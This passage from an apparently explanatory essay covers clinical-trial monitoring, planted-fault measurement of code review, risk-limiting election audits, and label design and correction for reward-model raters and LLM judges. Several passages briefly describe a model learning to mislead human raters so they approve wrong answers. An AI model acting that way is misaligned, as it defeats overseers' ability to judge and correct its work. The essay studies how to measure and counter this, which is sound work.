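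Sheetz and colleagues also collected 1,376 major or critical findings from company audits. They linked 11 percent to SDV and 39 percent to *source data review*, in which a monitor reads the records to judge whether the site is following the protocol. They conclude that monitors should do more review and less verification. That may be right, but monitors had probably corrected many copying errors before the auditors arrived, so the comparison understates what SDV contributes.

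A low correction rate also doesn't show how many errors remain. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on the quality of SDV and found no absolute measure of its accuracy. They warn against cutting SDV without knowing how many critical errors it catches. Sponsors could find out by planting errors, as the medical journals did with their reviewers.

### Choosing the data and the sites

*Risk-based monitoring* starts from a list of the data that the trial's conclusion and the patients' safety depend on. One German surgical trial, HASTA, compared stitching with stapling to close an opening in the bowel. Its published protocol, *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, lists the core data as consent, eligibility, the treatment performed, the primary and secondary outcomes, and serious adverse events. Under the risk-based plan, monitors verified those items rather than every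 entry.

HASTA took part in ADAMON, an experiment with monitoring in 11 academic trials. The ADAMON team rated each trial's risk by how dangerous the treatment was compared with standard care, whether there were other particular risks, and how simple the procedures were. The rating determined how much monitors checked (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*).

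| Trial and site | Usual number of visits | Patients whose key data monitors verify |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate risk, site with noticeable problems | At least three a year | At least 50% |
| Intermediate risk, site without noticeable problems | At least one a year | At least 20% |
| Low risk | One in total | At least 20% of those recruited so far |

Monitors also confirmed that patients existed and had consented. They did this for every patient in intermediate-risk trials and for everyone recruited by the time of the visit in low-risk trials. At intermediate-risk sites, they also checked every entry for one patient to catch mistakes the site was making with all its patients.

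Sampling is a good way to learn about a site, but it doesn't protect each patient well. If a site with 50 patients gives five of them the wrong dose, a random check of ten patients has a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five. But each of the five has only a 20 percent chance of being checked.

### The ADAMON trial

ADAMON randomly assigned 213 sites either to extensive monitoring, with full SDV for every patient, or to the risk-based plan. It left out high-risk trials, for which the two plans would have been nearly the same. Auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites without knowing how each site had been monitored.

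They counted a serious violation as a *major finding* if it was still uncorrected at the audit and involved consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of outcomes, or reporting of serious adverse events. This tracks the consequential claims much more closely than a count of copying errors would.

Auditors found at least one major violation for 64.2 percent of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59.2 percent at the other sites. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found that the monitoring plan had almost no effect. They estimate that extensive monitoring could lower the share of patients with a major finding by at most 8.2 percentage points. Extensive monitoring required about twice as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours at the sites.

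The overall result may hide a difference in safety reporting. Auditors found 23 serious adverse events that were never reported among 755 patients at extensively monitored sites (3.0 per 100 patients), and 50 among 863 patients at the other sites (5.8 per 100). With late reports included, the rates were much closer, at 17.0 and 18.8. Extensive monitoring may therefore have turned some missing reports into late ones, which the main result could not show because it counted both as major findings. The raw counts don't adjust for differences between trials or for clusters of missing reports at a few sites, so they are only a reason to check adverse events more closely when reducing visits.

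Neither plan seemed to prevent violations, since sites did no better with later patients than with earlier ones. The researchers had expected findings for 5 to 10 percent of patients, but the rates in individual trials ranged from 18 to 99 percent. They partly blame needlessly complicated or ambiguous protocol rules. Some findings were breaches of a rule's wording that did not defeat its purpose. Of the 292 findings about consent, 180 concerned the date beside the signature, and auditors found no evidence that anyone had entered a trial without knowing it. ADAMON did not test whether either plan made the trials' results more reliable.

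### Visiting the sites that look worst

TEMPER, reported by Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested whether central data can identify the sites that most need a visit. It used three large cancer trials that already had *triggers*, warning signs with set thresholds. A site might set off a trigger if more than 5 percent of its data items were missing or in question, if more than half of those had been outstanding for over three months, or if more than 20 percent of its patients had withdrawn. Staff could also add a trigger for "general concern". Every few months they reviewed the scores and usually chose to visit the sites with the highest totals.

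For each chosen site, the researchers also visited one with a similar number of patients but a low score, making 42 pairs. They called a finding *critical* if it could seriously harm patients' rights, safety or confidentiality, or if it raised doubts about key data. A *major* finding was less serious, such as a breach of the protocol that made some data questionable without affecting the trial's results. Several lesser findings together could count as one of a higher grade. The table gives the share of sites with at least one finding that central staff did not already know about.

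| Findings counted | High-scoring sites | Low-scoring sites | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major and critical | 88% | 81% | 7 points (−8 to 23) |
| Without late or missing re-consent | 86% | 60% | 26 points (8 to 44) |
| Without any consent findings | 69% | 45% | 24 points (3 to 44) |
| Critical only | 36% | 19% | 17 points (−2 to 35) |

The first row was the planned main result, and it was null. About half of the findings concerned re-consent, in which patients sign a new form when the information about side effects changes. These changes were typically minor, and a letter could have conveyed them. The second analysis excluded the re-consent findings. A committee that did not know which sites had high scores recommended it before anyone had seen the results, so it deserves more trust than an exclusion chosen afterwards, as in Wentworth's air conditioner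 test. The second analysis suggests that the triggers did identify worse sites, but a low score was no assurance of quality, since 60 percent of the low-scoring sites had a serious finding.

*Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* explains that the team had taken its triggers from existing practice, without evidence that they worked. Only three showed even a modest link with findings: slow answers to queries, protocol deviations and general concern. Two popular triggers, high recruitment and slow return of forms, showed no clear link. With so many comparisons, chance could explain some of this, but a staff member's general concern did at least as well as most of the numerical triggers.

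### The other comparisons

*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 Cochrane review, found only eight studies that had compared monitoring strategies prospectively. Two large ones, including ADAMON, compared risk-based with extensive monitoring and together gave a risk ratio of 1.03 for major or critical findings (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Risk-based monitoring could plausibly produce anywhere from a fifth fewer findings to a third more. Cochrane has moderate confidence that it is not inferior. For visits guided by triggers, the interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55, which is too wide to be useful.

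In START, an international HIV trial, all sites had central and local checks, and a random selection also had annual visits. Monitors recorded major or critical findings for 6.4 percent of participants at visited sites and 3.8 percent at the others. The visits cost about $2 million extra and found problems that the other checks missed, but none of those problems seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results.

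Another study compared full SDV with SDV of selected data. Selective SDV left errors in about 1.5 percent more of the data overall and created more work for data managers. The study counted errors of any kind, so most may not have mattered to the trial's conclusion.

### What the 2025 guideline requires

The main international standard for running trials is the Good Clinical Practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Regulators adopted its third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025. According to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026), it took effect in the European Union that July, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued its final guidance in September. A second annex, on newer kinds of trial and data, takes effect in the EU in January 2027.

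EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) makes sponsors responsible for identifying the factors critical to a trial's quality and the risks to them. Sponsors should base the amount and kind of monitoring on those risks, and pay particular attention to patients' safety and the trial's outcomes. If results go outside an acceptable range, sponsors should investigate whether there is a systemic problem and describe important cases in the trial report.

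Source data verification (SDV) remains part of monitoring. Monitors should verify the data that the monitoring plan identifies as "of higher criticality", but they may check only a sample. They should also look for outliers, data that vary too little, and signs of manipulation. Central monitoring can reduce the number of site visits or, in some trials, replace them. Sheetz and colleagues point out that full SDV was never required, even before these changes.

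Like the audit risk model, the approach depends on people judging the risks correctly. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, a study of 43 Swiss projects that used ADAMON's risk categories, found fewer problems during visits to the high-risk projects, perhaps because their teams had planned more carefully. A high rating is not a reliable guide to where monitors will find mistakes, but the ratings are still useful because a mistake in a high-risk trial can do more harm.

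Academic trials adopted central monitoring early. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports that 36 of 37 British trials units surveyed in November 2018 used it to guide, target or supplement visits. Academic teams had long done less on-site checking because they couldn't afford more. Hamidi and colleagues cite much lower figures for industry before the pandemic, with 20 percent for reduced SDV and 16 percent for centralised monitoring. All these figures predate E6(R3), so they don't measure how far sponsors have changed since. The $6.1 million check of I-SPY COVID shows that at least one funder still wanted extensive SDV after regulators had spent years encouraging alternatives.

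### Sites that look like the others

Central statistical monitoring looks for sites whose data differ from those of other sites. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) describes software that typically calculates at least 500 p-values for each site and combines them into one inconsistency score. The software applies the same tests to all the clinical data, regardless of medical importance. If a site's data look unusual, the trial team investigates.

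The researchers, most of whom work for the company CluePoints, studied 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. Scores improved in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent in two older trials that had not used the method. The second figure is how often an unusual score improves without any intervention. The two rates are hard to compare because the older trials contributed only 43 sites, whose final scores were measured at the end of the trial. In the main group, the final score was taken on the day the team closed its last query about the site, and a team is more likely to close a query once the numbers look normal.

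More importantly, the researchers measured improvement with the same kind of score that had flagged the sites. In one illustration, a site's average patient temperature is 35.5°C when the trial's average is 36.9°C. Six months after the team opens a query, the site's average is 36.3°C, which the method counts as a 50 percent improvement. The score would improve whether the site had replaced a faulty thermometer or its staff had learned which readings prompt queries. It also couldn't detect a mistake that every site made, for example because the protocol told them all to measure an outcome badly.

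Statistical checks are better than SDV at detecting invented data. Staff can easily write the same false number in the record and the database, but it is much harder to invent hundreds of measurements that vary as real ones do. Someone still has to visit the site to find out whether a strange pattern comes from fraud, a broken instrument or an unusual group of patients.

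## How to direct checking effort and labels at the claim that matters

Sponsors of clinical trials now decide which data matter before they decide how much to verify. Other overseers can work in the same order. Take a reviewer who has five hours to check a change to a program that handles invoices:

1. Write down the claim that approval depends on. "The change is good" is too vague to check, but "no customer can open another customer's invoice" is specific enough for somebody to prove it wrong.
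2. Ask what anyone would observe if the claim were false. Here, a request from one customer would return another customer's invoice.
3. Measure how often each available check detects that.
4. Spend the time where it prevents the most loss.
5. Pick some of the work at random and examine it fully, whatever the other checks found.

An overseer can rule out many popular checks by asking whether their results would differ if the claim were false. Code that leaks invoices can still have tidy variable names, and it can pass its test suite unless one of the tests makes the request that exposes the leak. Wirecard's auditors collected letters from a trustee that would have looked the same whether or not the money existed.

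### Measuring a check with planted errors

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to find out how many their reviewers caught. A company can do the same with code each month. Someone who doesn't review code adds known faults to a few changes, records where they are and, before release, removes any that reviewers missed. The faults should resemble the failure the company fears. Misspelled comments are easy to plant, but how often reviewers catch them is a poor measure of how often they would catch a bug that leaks invoices.

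If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 60 percent, though with so few plants it could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. A year's worth, 240 plants, would narrow that to about 6 points either way. At a 60 percent rate, if reviewers found 30 real faults in the same period, there were probably about 50 in total, and they missed about 20.

That estimate holds only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 30 percent of real faults, the 30 they caught were out of 100, and 70 got through. The company also has to count objections to changes with no planted fault, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted fault.

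Planting faults adds a modest amount of direct work. If 2 percent of changes contain a planted fault, reviewers spend about 2 percent of their time on those changes, and somebody has to write the faults. But the results don't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, and the people who plant faults often have the same training and blind spots as the people who look for them. Planted faults also can't show whether the change was worth making.

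### Where to spend the next hour

Let *p* be the probability that a fault is present, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *h* the hours spent looking for it. A common assumption is that the chance of finding a fault that is there is 1 − e^(−*kh*), where *k* measures how easy it is to find. The expected loss that remains is then

*p* × *L* × e^(−*kh*).

A little more time reduces this at a rate of

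*p* × *L* × *k*e^(−*kh*) per hour,

which is the probability of the fault, times the loss, times the added chance of detection. The reviewer should spend the next hour wherever this product is largest. The audit risk model also multiplies probabilities, but it contains no term for the size of the loss.

In the invoice example, the change has a 0.3 probability of a style fault, which would do 1 unit of harm and is easy to find (*k* = 1). It has a 0.05 probability of a serious fault, such as a leak, which would do 100 units of harm and is hard to find (*k* = 0.2). Teams can estimate *k* by planting faults and measuring how many reviewers catch. If *k* is 0.2, reviewers catch about 18 percent of the planted faults in one hour and 63 percent in five.

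| Hours on style | Hours on the serious fault | Expected loss per change | Faults found per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 29.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

At first, searching for the serious fault reduces the expected loss at a rate of 0.05 × 100 × 0.2, or 1 unit per hour, compared with 0.3 for checking style. The rate for the serious fault falls as the search goes on, but it takes about six hours to reach 0.3, so all five hours should go to the serious fault. A reviewer with more than six hours should split each hour after the sixth into about 50 minutes on the serious fault and 10 on style.

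The answer depends heavily on *k*. If the reviewer's only method for finding leaks had a *k* below 0.06, the reviewer should check style first, even though a leak does 100 times as much damage. The reviewer should then look for a better test, because more time would help little. Doubling *k* from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce the risk from leaks as much as five extra hours of checking.

Search theorists worked on this problem long before software review. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) describes the task as dividing a fixed amount of effort to maximise the chance of finding an object. He thought the exponential formula was fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for others. Hauser and McCarthy applied similar reasoning to invasive species in *Streamlining 'search and destroy'* (2009). Surveillance teams had typically searched where a species was most likely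 to be, but sites also differ in their value and in how easily the species can be detected and controlled.

The exponential formula can mislead in code review too. It implies that a reviewer will find any fault given enough time, but one who doesn't understand the access rules may never find a leak in them. It also implies that the first hour is the most productive. If the reviewer must read for two hours before she can recognise a leak, the first hour looks worthless, and if she applies the rule one hour at a time, she will spend all five hours on style. She should compare whole plans instead. Two hours of reading and three of searching leave an expected loss of 3.0, which is still much better than 5.0.

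### Paying people for the faults they find

A reviewer who spends five hours on style finds about nine times as many faults as one who looks for the leak. A manager who rewards reviewers for the number of faults they find will therefore give the larger reward for the worse plan.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a job has several parts, pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them. They cite critics of test-score bonuses for teachers, who feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

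Their clearest result concerns a building contractor. The customer can measure whether she finishes on time but not her attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. For a flat fee, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and divide them between speed and detail as the customer wishes, because she doesn't mind how she divides them. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour on detail, so she moves all her hours to speed. The customer therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor is happy to take financial risks.

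Real workers usually respond less sharply than the result predicts. It assumes that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another, and that the contractor has no reason of her own to prefer careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus for the measurable task is more attractive when doing that task makes the other one easier. For example, a reviewer who tidies unfamiliar code may understand it well enough to notice a leak.

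A manager could also weight the bonus by the loss that each fault would have caused. In the example, looking for the leak would then earn about ten times as much as looking for style faults. However, someone would have to estimate each loss, and reviewers who miss a leak may be paid as usual for years before anyone discovers it. Planted faults help because the manager knows when a reviewer has missed one, but reviewers may learn to recognise them.

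Separating the tasks avoids some of these difficulties. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give another the rest. A software team could let a formatting program handle style and pay people a salary to look for leaks.

Developers who train language models can't copy the flat fee, because a model would learn nothing from a constant reward. They have to find a way to measure the important part of the work, at least roughly. Election officials have found an unusually good way to do that.

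### An audit whose size follows from the claim

A *risk-limiting audit* tests the claim that the reported winner of an election really won. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that they will stop early if the reported winner actually lost. People sometimes mistake this for the chance that the final result is wrong (Lindeman and Stark, 2012).

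In a *comparison audit*, officials compare each sampled ballot with the voting system's record of it. The worst error on a single ballot is a vote for the runner-up recorded as a vote for the winner, since correcting it reduces the lead by two votes. If the reported lead is 5 percent of the ballots cast, such errors must affect at least 2.5 percent of ballots to change the result. The chance that 96 random ballots include none of them is 0.975⁹⁶, or about 9 percent. Smaller errors would have to affect more ballots, so they would be easier to find.

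Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10 percent risk limit, when the sample contains no discrepancies, is

ballots to check = 4.8 / margin,

where the margin is the winner's lead divided by all the ballots cast. A margin of 5 percent gives 96. The 4.8 includes a small safety factor, since the reasoning above would give about 4.6. If officials find one ballot with a two-vote error in the winner's favour, they must check another 140. The total number of ballots does not appear in the rule, so a 5 percent margin requires 96 whether ten thousand people voted or ten million.

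If the voting system has no record of individual ballots, officials can use a *ballot-polling audit*, in which they look only at how the sampled votes split. This takes many more ballots when the race is close. The table assumes two candidates and no invalid votes.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots to compare, with no discrepancies | Expected ballots to poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 24 | 120 |
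| 55% | 10% | 48 | 480 |
| 52% | 4% | 120 | 3,860 |

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that halving the margin doubles the size of a comparison audit but roughly quadruples the size of a polling audit. Stark (2023) calculated that auditing a statewide contest in California with a 5 percent risk limit would require about 70 ballots if officials compared single ballots and about 26,700 if they compared whole batches. His method lets officials compare single ballots even where they have only precinct totals. Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, and he estimates that about 1,300 would have been enough.

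Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, after a Senate race that the Democrat won by 12 points. With a margin that wide, comparing about 40 individual ballots with their machine records would be enough for a 10 percent risk limit. State officials said 16 states already use the process (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*).

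The audit establishes only who won according to the paper ballots. If somebody has added, altered or lost ballots, a perfect match with the voting system's records is little evidence of who really won. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check first that the ballots stayed secure, and say that without convincing evidence of this the audit "might be mere theater".

Sampling works well for ballots because a wrong result requires many wrong ballots. It is less suited to most claims about software, where one faulty line in a million can leak every invoice and a random sample of 96 lines will almost certainly miss it. But it does suit claims about rates, including many claims about training data. If a developer wants to know whether at least 95 percent of a set of labels are right, checking 45 random labels and finding no errors is enough for a 10 percent risk limit, because 0.95⁴⁵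 is just under 0.10.

### What to ask a rater

Raters who label data for a reward model often just choose the better of two answers. That choice mixes correctness with tone, length and layout, so a developer can't tell which the rater was judging. A better form would ask raters to judge each one separately.

| What the rater enters | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|
| Correct, incorrect or unable to tell | Trains the model to score correctness |
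| Quality of presentation | Ranks answers that have the same verdict on correctness |
| For an incorrect answer, where the error is and why it is one | Has another person confirm the error |
| For a correct answer, what the rater checked | Finds out whether the verdict rests on the claim or on something easier |

When graders use presentation only to rank answers with the same verdict, a tidy wrong answer can't beat a plain correct one, provided the verdicts are right. This resembles the rubric repairs that stop an answer from making up for a serious failure with several easy points.

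A label is more useful when it states where the error is, because judges often reject flawed work without finding the flaw. Confirming an error at a stated location also takes much less time than searching the whole answer. When a rater finds no error, a list of what she checked is the only way to tell a careful approval from a guess. For example, "I ran it on an empty file and a very large one" is much better evidence than "looks right".

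Asking overseers separate questions doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently. In the experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, a confident tone distorted even how people marked errors. Separate questions still help, because they at least let a developer measure that distortion.

The "unable to tell" option works only if raters have a reason to use it. Jain and colleagues offered their fact-checkers "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and scored it as wrong. That is reasonable in a test of accuracy, but when collecting training data it would lead unsure raters to guess. A developer could instead pay 10 cents for a correct verdict, 7 cents for "unable to tell", and nothing for a wrong verdict. Raters who were less than 70 percent sure would then earn more on average by choosing "unable to tell". But raters could also choose it every time and collect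 7 cents per answer without reading any, so the developer would have to include some easy answers with known verdicts and drop raters who claimed they couldn't judge them.

Answers that raters can't judge, or at least a random sample of them, should go to experts. Discarding them all would leave only easy cases in the training set. Treating them as rejections, as Wen's team did in its experiment with timed raters, would penalise answers for being hard to check.

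Asking more raters the same question helps somewhat. Jain and colleagues' raters were right 75.1 percent of the time individually, and a majority vote of about five or six was right 80.6 percent of the time. Each rater managed about 25 sentences an hour, so each majority vote took about 13 minutes of work in total. But voting removes only the mistakes that raters make independently, so a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for lists, would remain.

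### Pairs that differ only in style

A developer can measure how style affects ratings without knowing which answers are correct. They rewrite each answer to change only its formatting or tone, then show each rater one version at random. If raters call 60 percent of the plain versions correct and 72 percent of the formatted ones, formatting accounts for the 12-point difference, because the content is the same. A small difference shows that raters aren't swayed by that feature, but they could still be wrong about the answers.

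Such pairs are fairly cheap. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's preferences with those of reward models, they collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs and paid $1 per judgment (about $15 an hour), for a total of about $300 per feature before fees. Raters could answer "tie" and had to write a short justification.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used similar pairs to retrain reward models. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as heavy jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the worse answer to add it. They trained the models on these new pairs, in which the better answer always lacked the feature.

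Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed.

The researchers call the two increases overcorrection. Even before the retraining, the models favored flattery less than people did, and lists about as much. The design of the pairs probably contributed, because training on pairs in which only the worse answer has the feature teaches a model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. A balanced set would also contain pairs in which the better answer has the feature. The correction in *Patterning in Practice* also pushed in one direction, and it lowered accuracy when the correct answer had the more elaborate style by about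 as much as it raised accuracy when the wrong answer did.

A rewrite can also change which answer is better, for example if the model fixes a mistake while adding jargon. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a pair only if the feature appears in the rewritten answer alone and the originally better answer is still better in substance. This and a length filter left between 528 and 811 new pairs for each of three reward models. The filter is useful, but whoever applies it has to judge substance without being swayed by style, and that ability was already in doubt.

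### Correcting cheap labels with an expert sample

Better forms and balanced pairs will not remove every error. A developer can estimate how many remain by having experts relabel a random sample of the answers, with no time limit and without seeing the original labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form displayed an AI judge's verdict, which would have biased the human labels towards that verdict.

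Consider 10,000 answers, of which raters labelled 80 percent correct. Experts examine 400 at random. They find that a quarter of the answers labelled correct are wrong, and that a tenth of those labelled incorrect are in fact correct. The true rate is therefore about

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.62.

The raters overstated the share of correct answers by 18 percentage points. They approved 97 percent of the correct answers and 53 percent of the wrong ones, so a correct answer was only about 1.8 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one.

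The estimate is accurate to within about 4 points either way. The 400 expert verdicts alone would have given 62 percent to within about 5 points, so the 10,000 cheap labels added about as much precision as 150 more expert verdicts. That is a modest gain for 400 hours of labeling, at 25 labels an hour. The experts would need the same time for their 400 verdicts if each took an hour. Cheap labels are still necessary for training because it needs a verdict on every answer, but a developer who only wants to know how good a model is may do better to pay for expert verdicts.

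### When the correction can be reused

Experts are expensive, so developers are tempted to use one expert sample to correct the labels on later batches. There are two common ways to do this. The calculation above, called *conditional calibration*, assumes that a label keeps its meaning, so that a quarter of approved answers will be wrong in the next batch too. The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from medical testing, assumes that raters keep their error rates:

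true rate = (share labelled correct − false positive rate) / (share of correct answers approved − false positive rate).

The two methods agree on the original batch but can differ widely on a later one, as these worked examples show.

| Batch | Truly correct | Labelled correct | Conditional calibration | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 80% | 62% | 62% |
| Worse model, raters' error rates unchanged | 40% | 70% | 56% | 40% |
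| Model has learned to mislead raters, who now approve 80% of wrong answers | 62% | 90% | 69% | 86% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends Rogan–Gladen for language models used as judges because it allows for a change in the share of correct answers, as the middle row shows. The bottom row shows the more dangerous case for anyone who trains a model on the labels. Training can raise the raters' false positive rate, as it did in Wen's experiment, and neither method can detect this from old expert verdicts. A developer therefore needs a new expert sample after each substantial round of training.

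Lee and colleagues tested the correction on visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena. They treated the votes as the truth, had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs, and used a tenth of the votes to estimate the model's error rates. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models. In another example, it took about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points.

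They also asked when correcting the judge with human labels works better than using those labels alone to answer the question. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers has to be right more than 85 percent of the time, even with unlimited machine labels. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. With the raters and 400 expert verdicts in the invoice-sized example, Rogan–Gladen would be accurate only to within about 7 or 8 points, which is worse than using the expert verdicts alone. So conditional calibration is the better choice for the batch the experts sampled.

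Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when developers take a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct another model's scores. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a measure of how well the judge separates correct from incorrect answers, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the borrowed rates. On biology questions, this measure was 0.38 for one judge on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, correcting with borrowed rates confidently favoured the less accurate model. In some simulations, it was worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

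Too few expert labels can also make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated how often language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it had only three human-labelled examples of a missing title, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Readers can tell that a negative rate is wrong, but a correction based on ten examples might be just as unreliable and still look plausible.

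*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method carefully to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper made similar points. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments with known answers, then used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Their confidence intervals allowed for the small number of checked pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs, which they called plausible but untested.

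### Checking the work that nobody doubts

Overseers with little expert time usually want to spend it on the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues gave people only the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident, about 15 percent of the total, and overall accuracy rose.

But their figures imply that the fact-checker made about 111 mistakes on those 280 sentences and about 125 on the 1,638 that nobody would have checked. It was right about 92 percent of the time on the second group, where it was confident, but that group was large enough to contain more than half of the mistakes. Sending doubtful cases to people is an efficient way to find errors, because each one is five times as likely to be wrong, but it can't show how many errors remain in the cases nobody checks.

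A random sample of the confident cases can reveal mistakes among them. An expert who checked 100 such sentences would expect to find about eight mistakes. If several involved the same subject or kind of source, the developer could add sentences with that subject or kind of source to the cases that people always check. The sample needs about 300 cases to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1 percent of cases. For a problem that affects one case in 10,000, it needs about 30,000, and the developer would do better to work out what the failure would look like and search for it directly.
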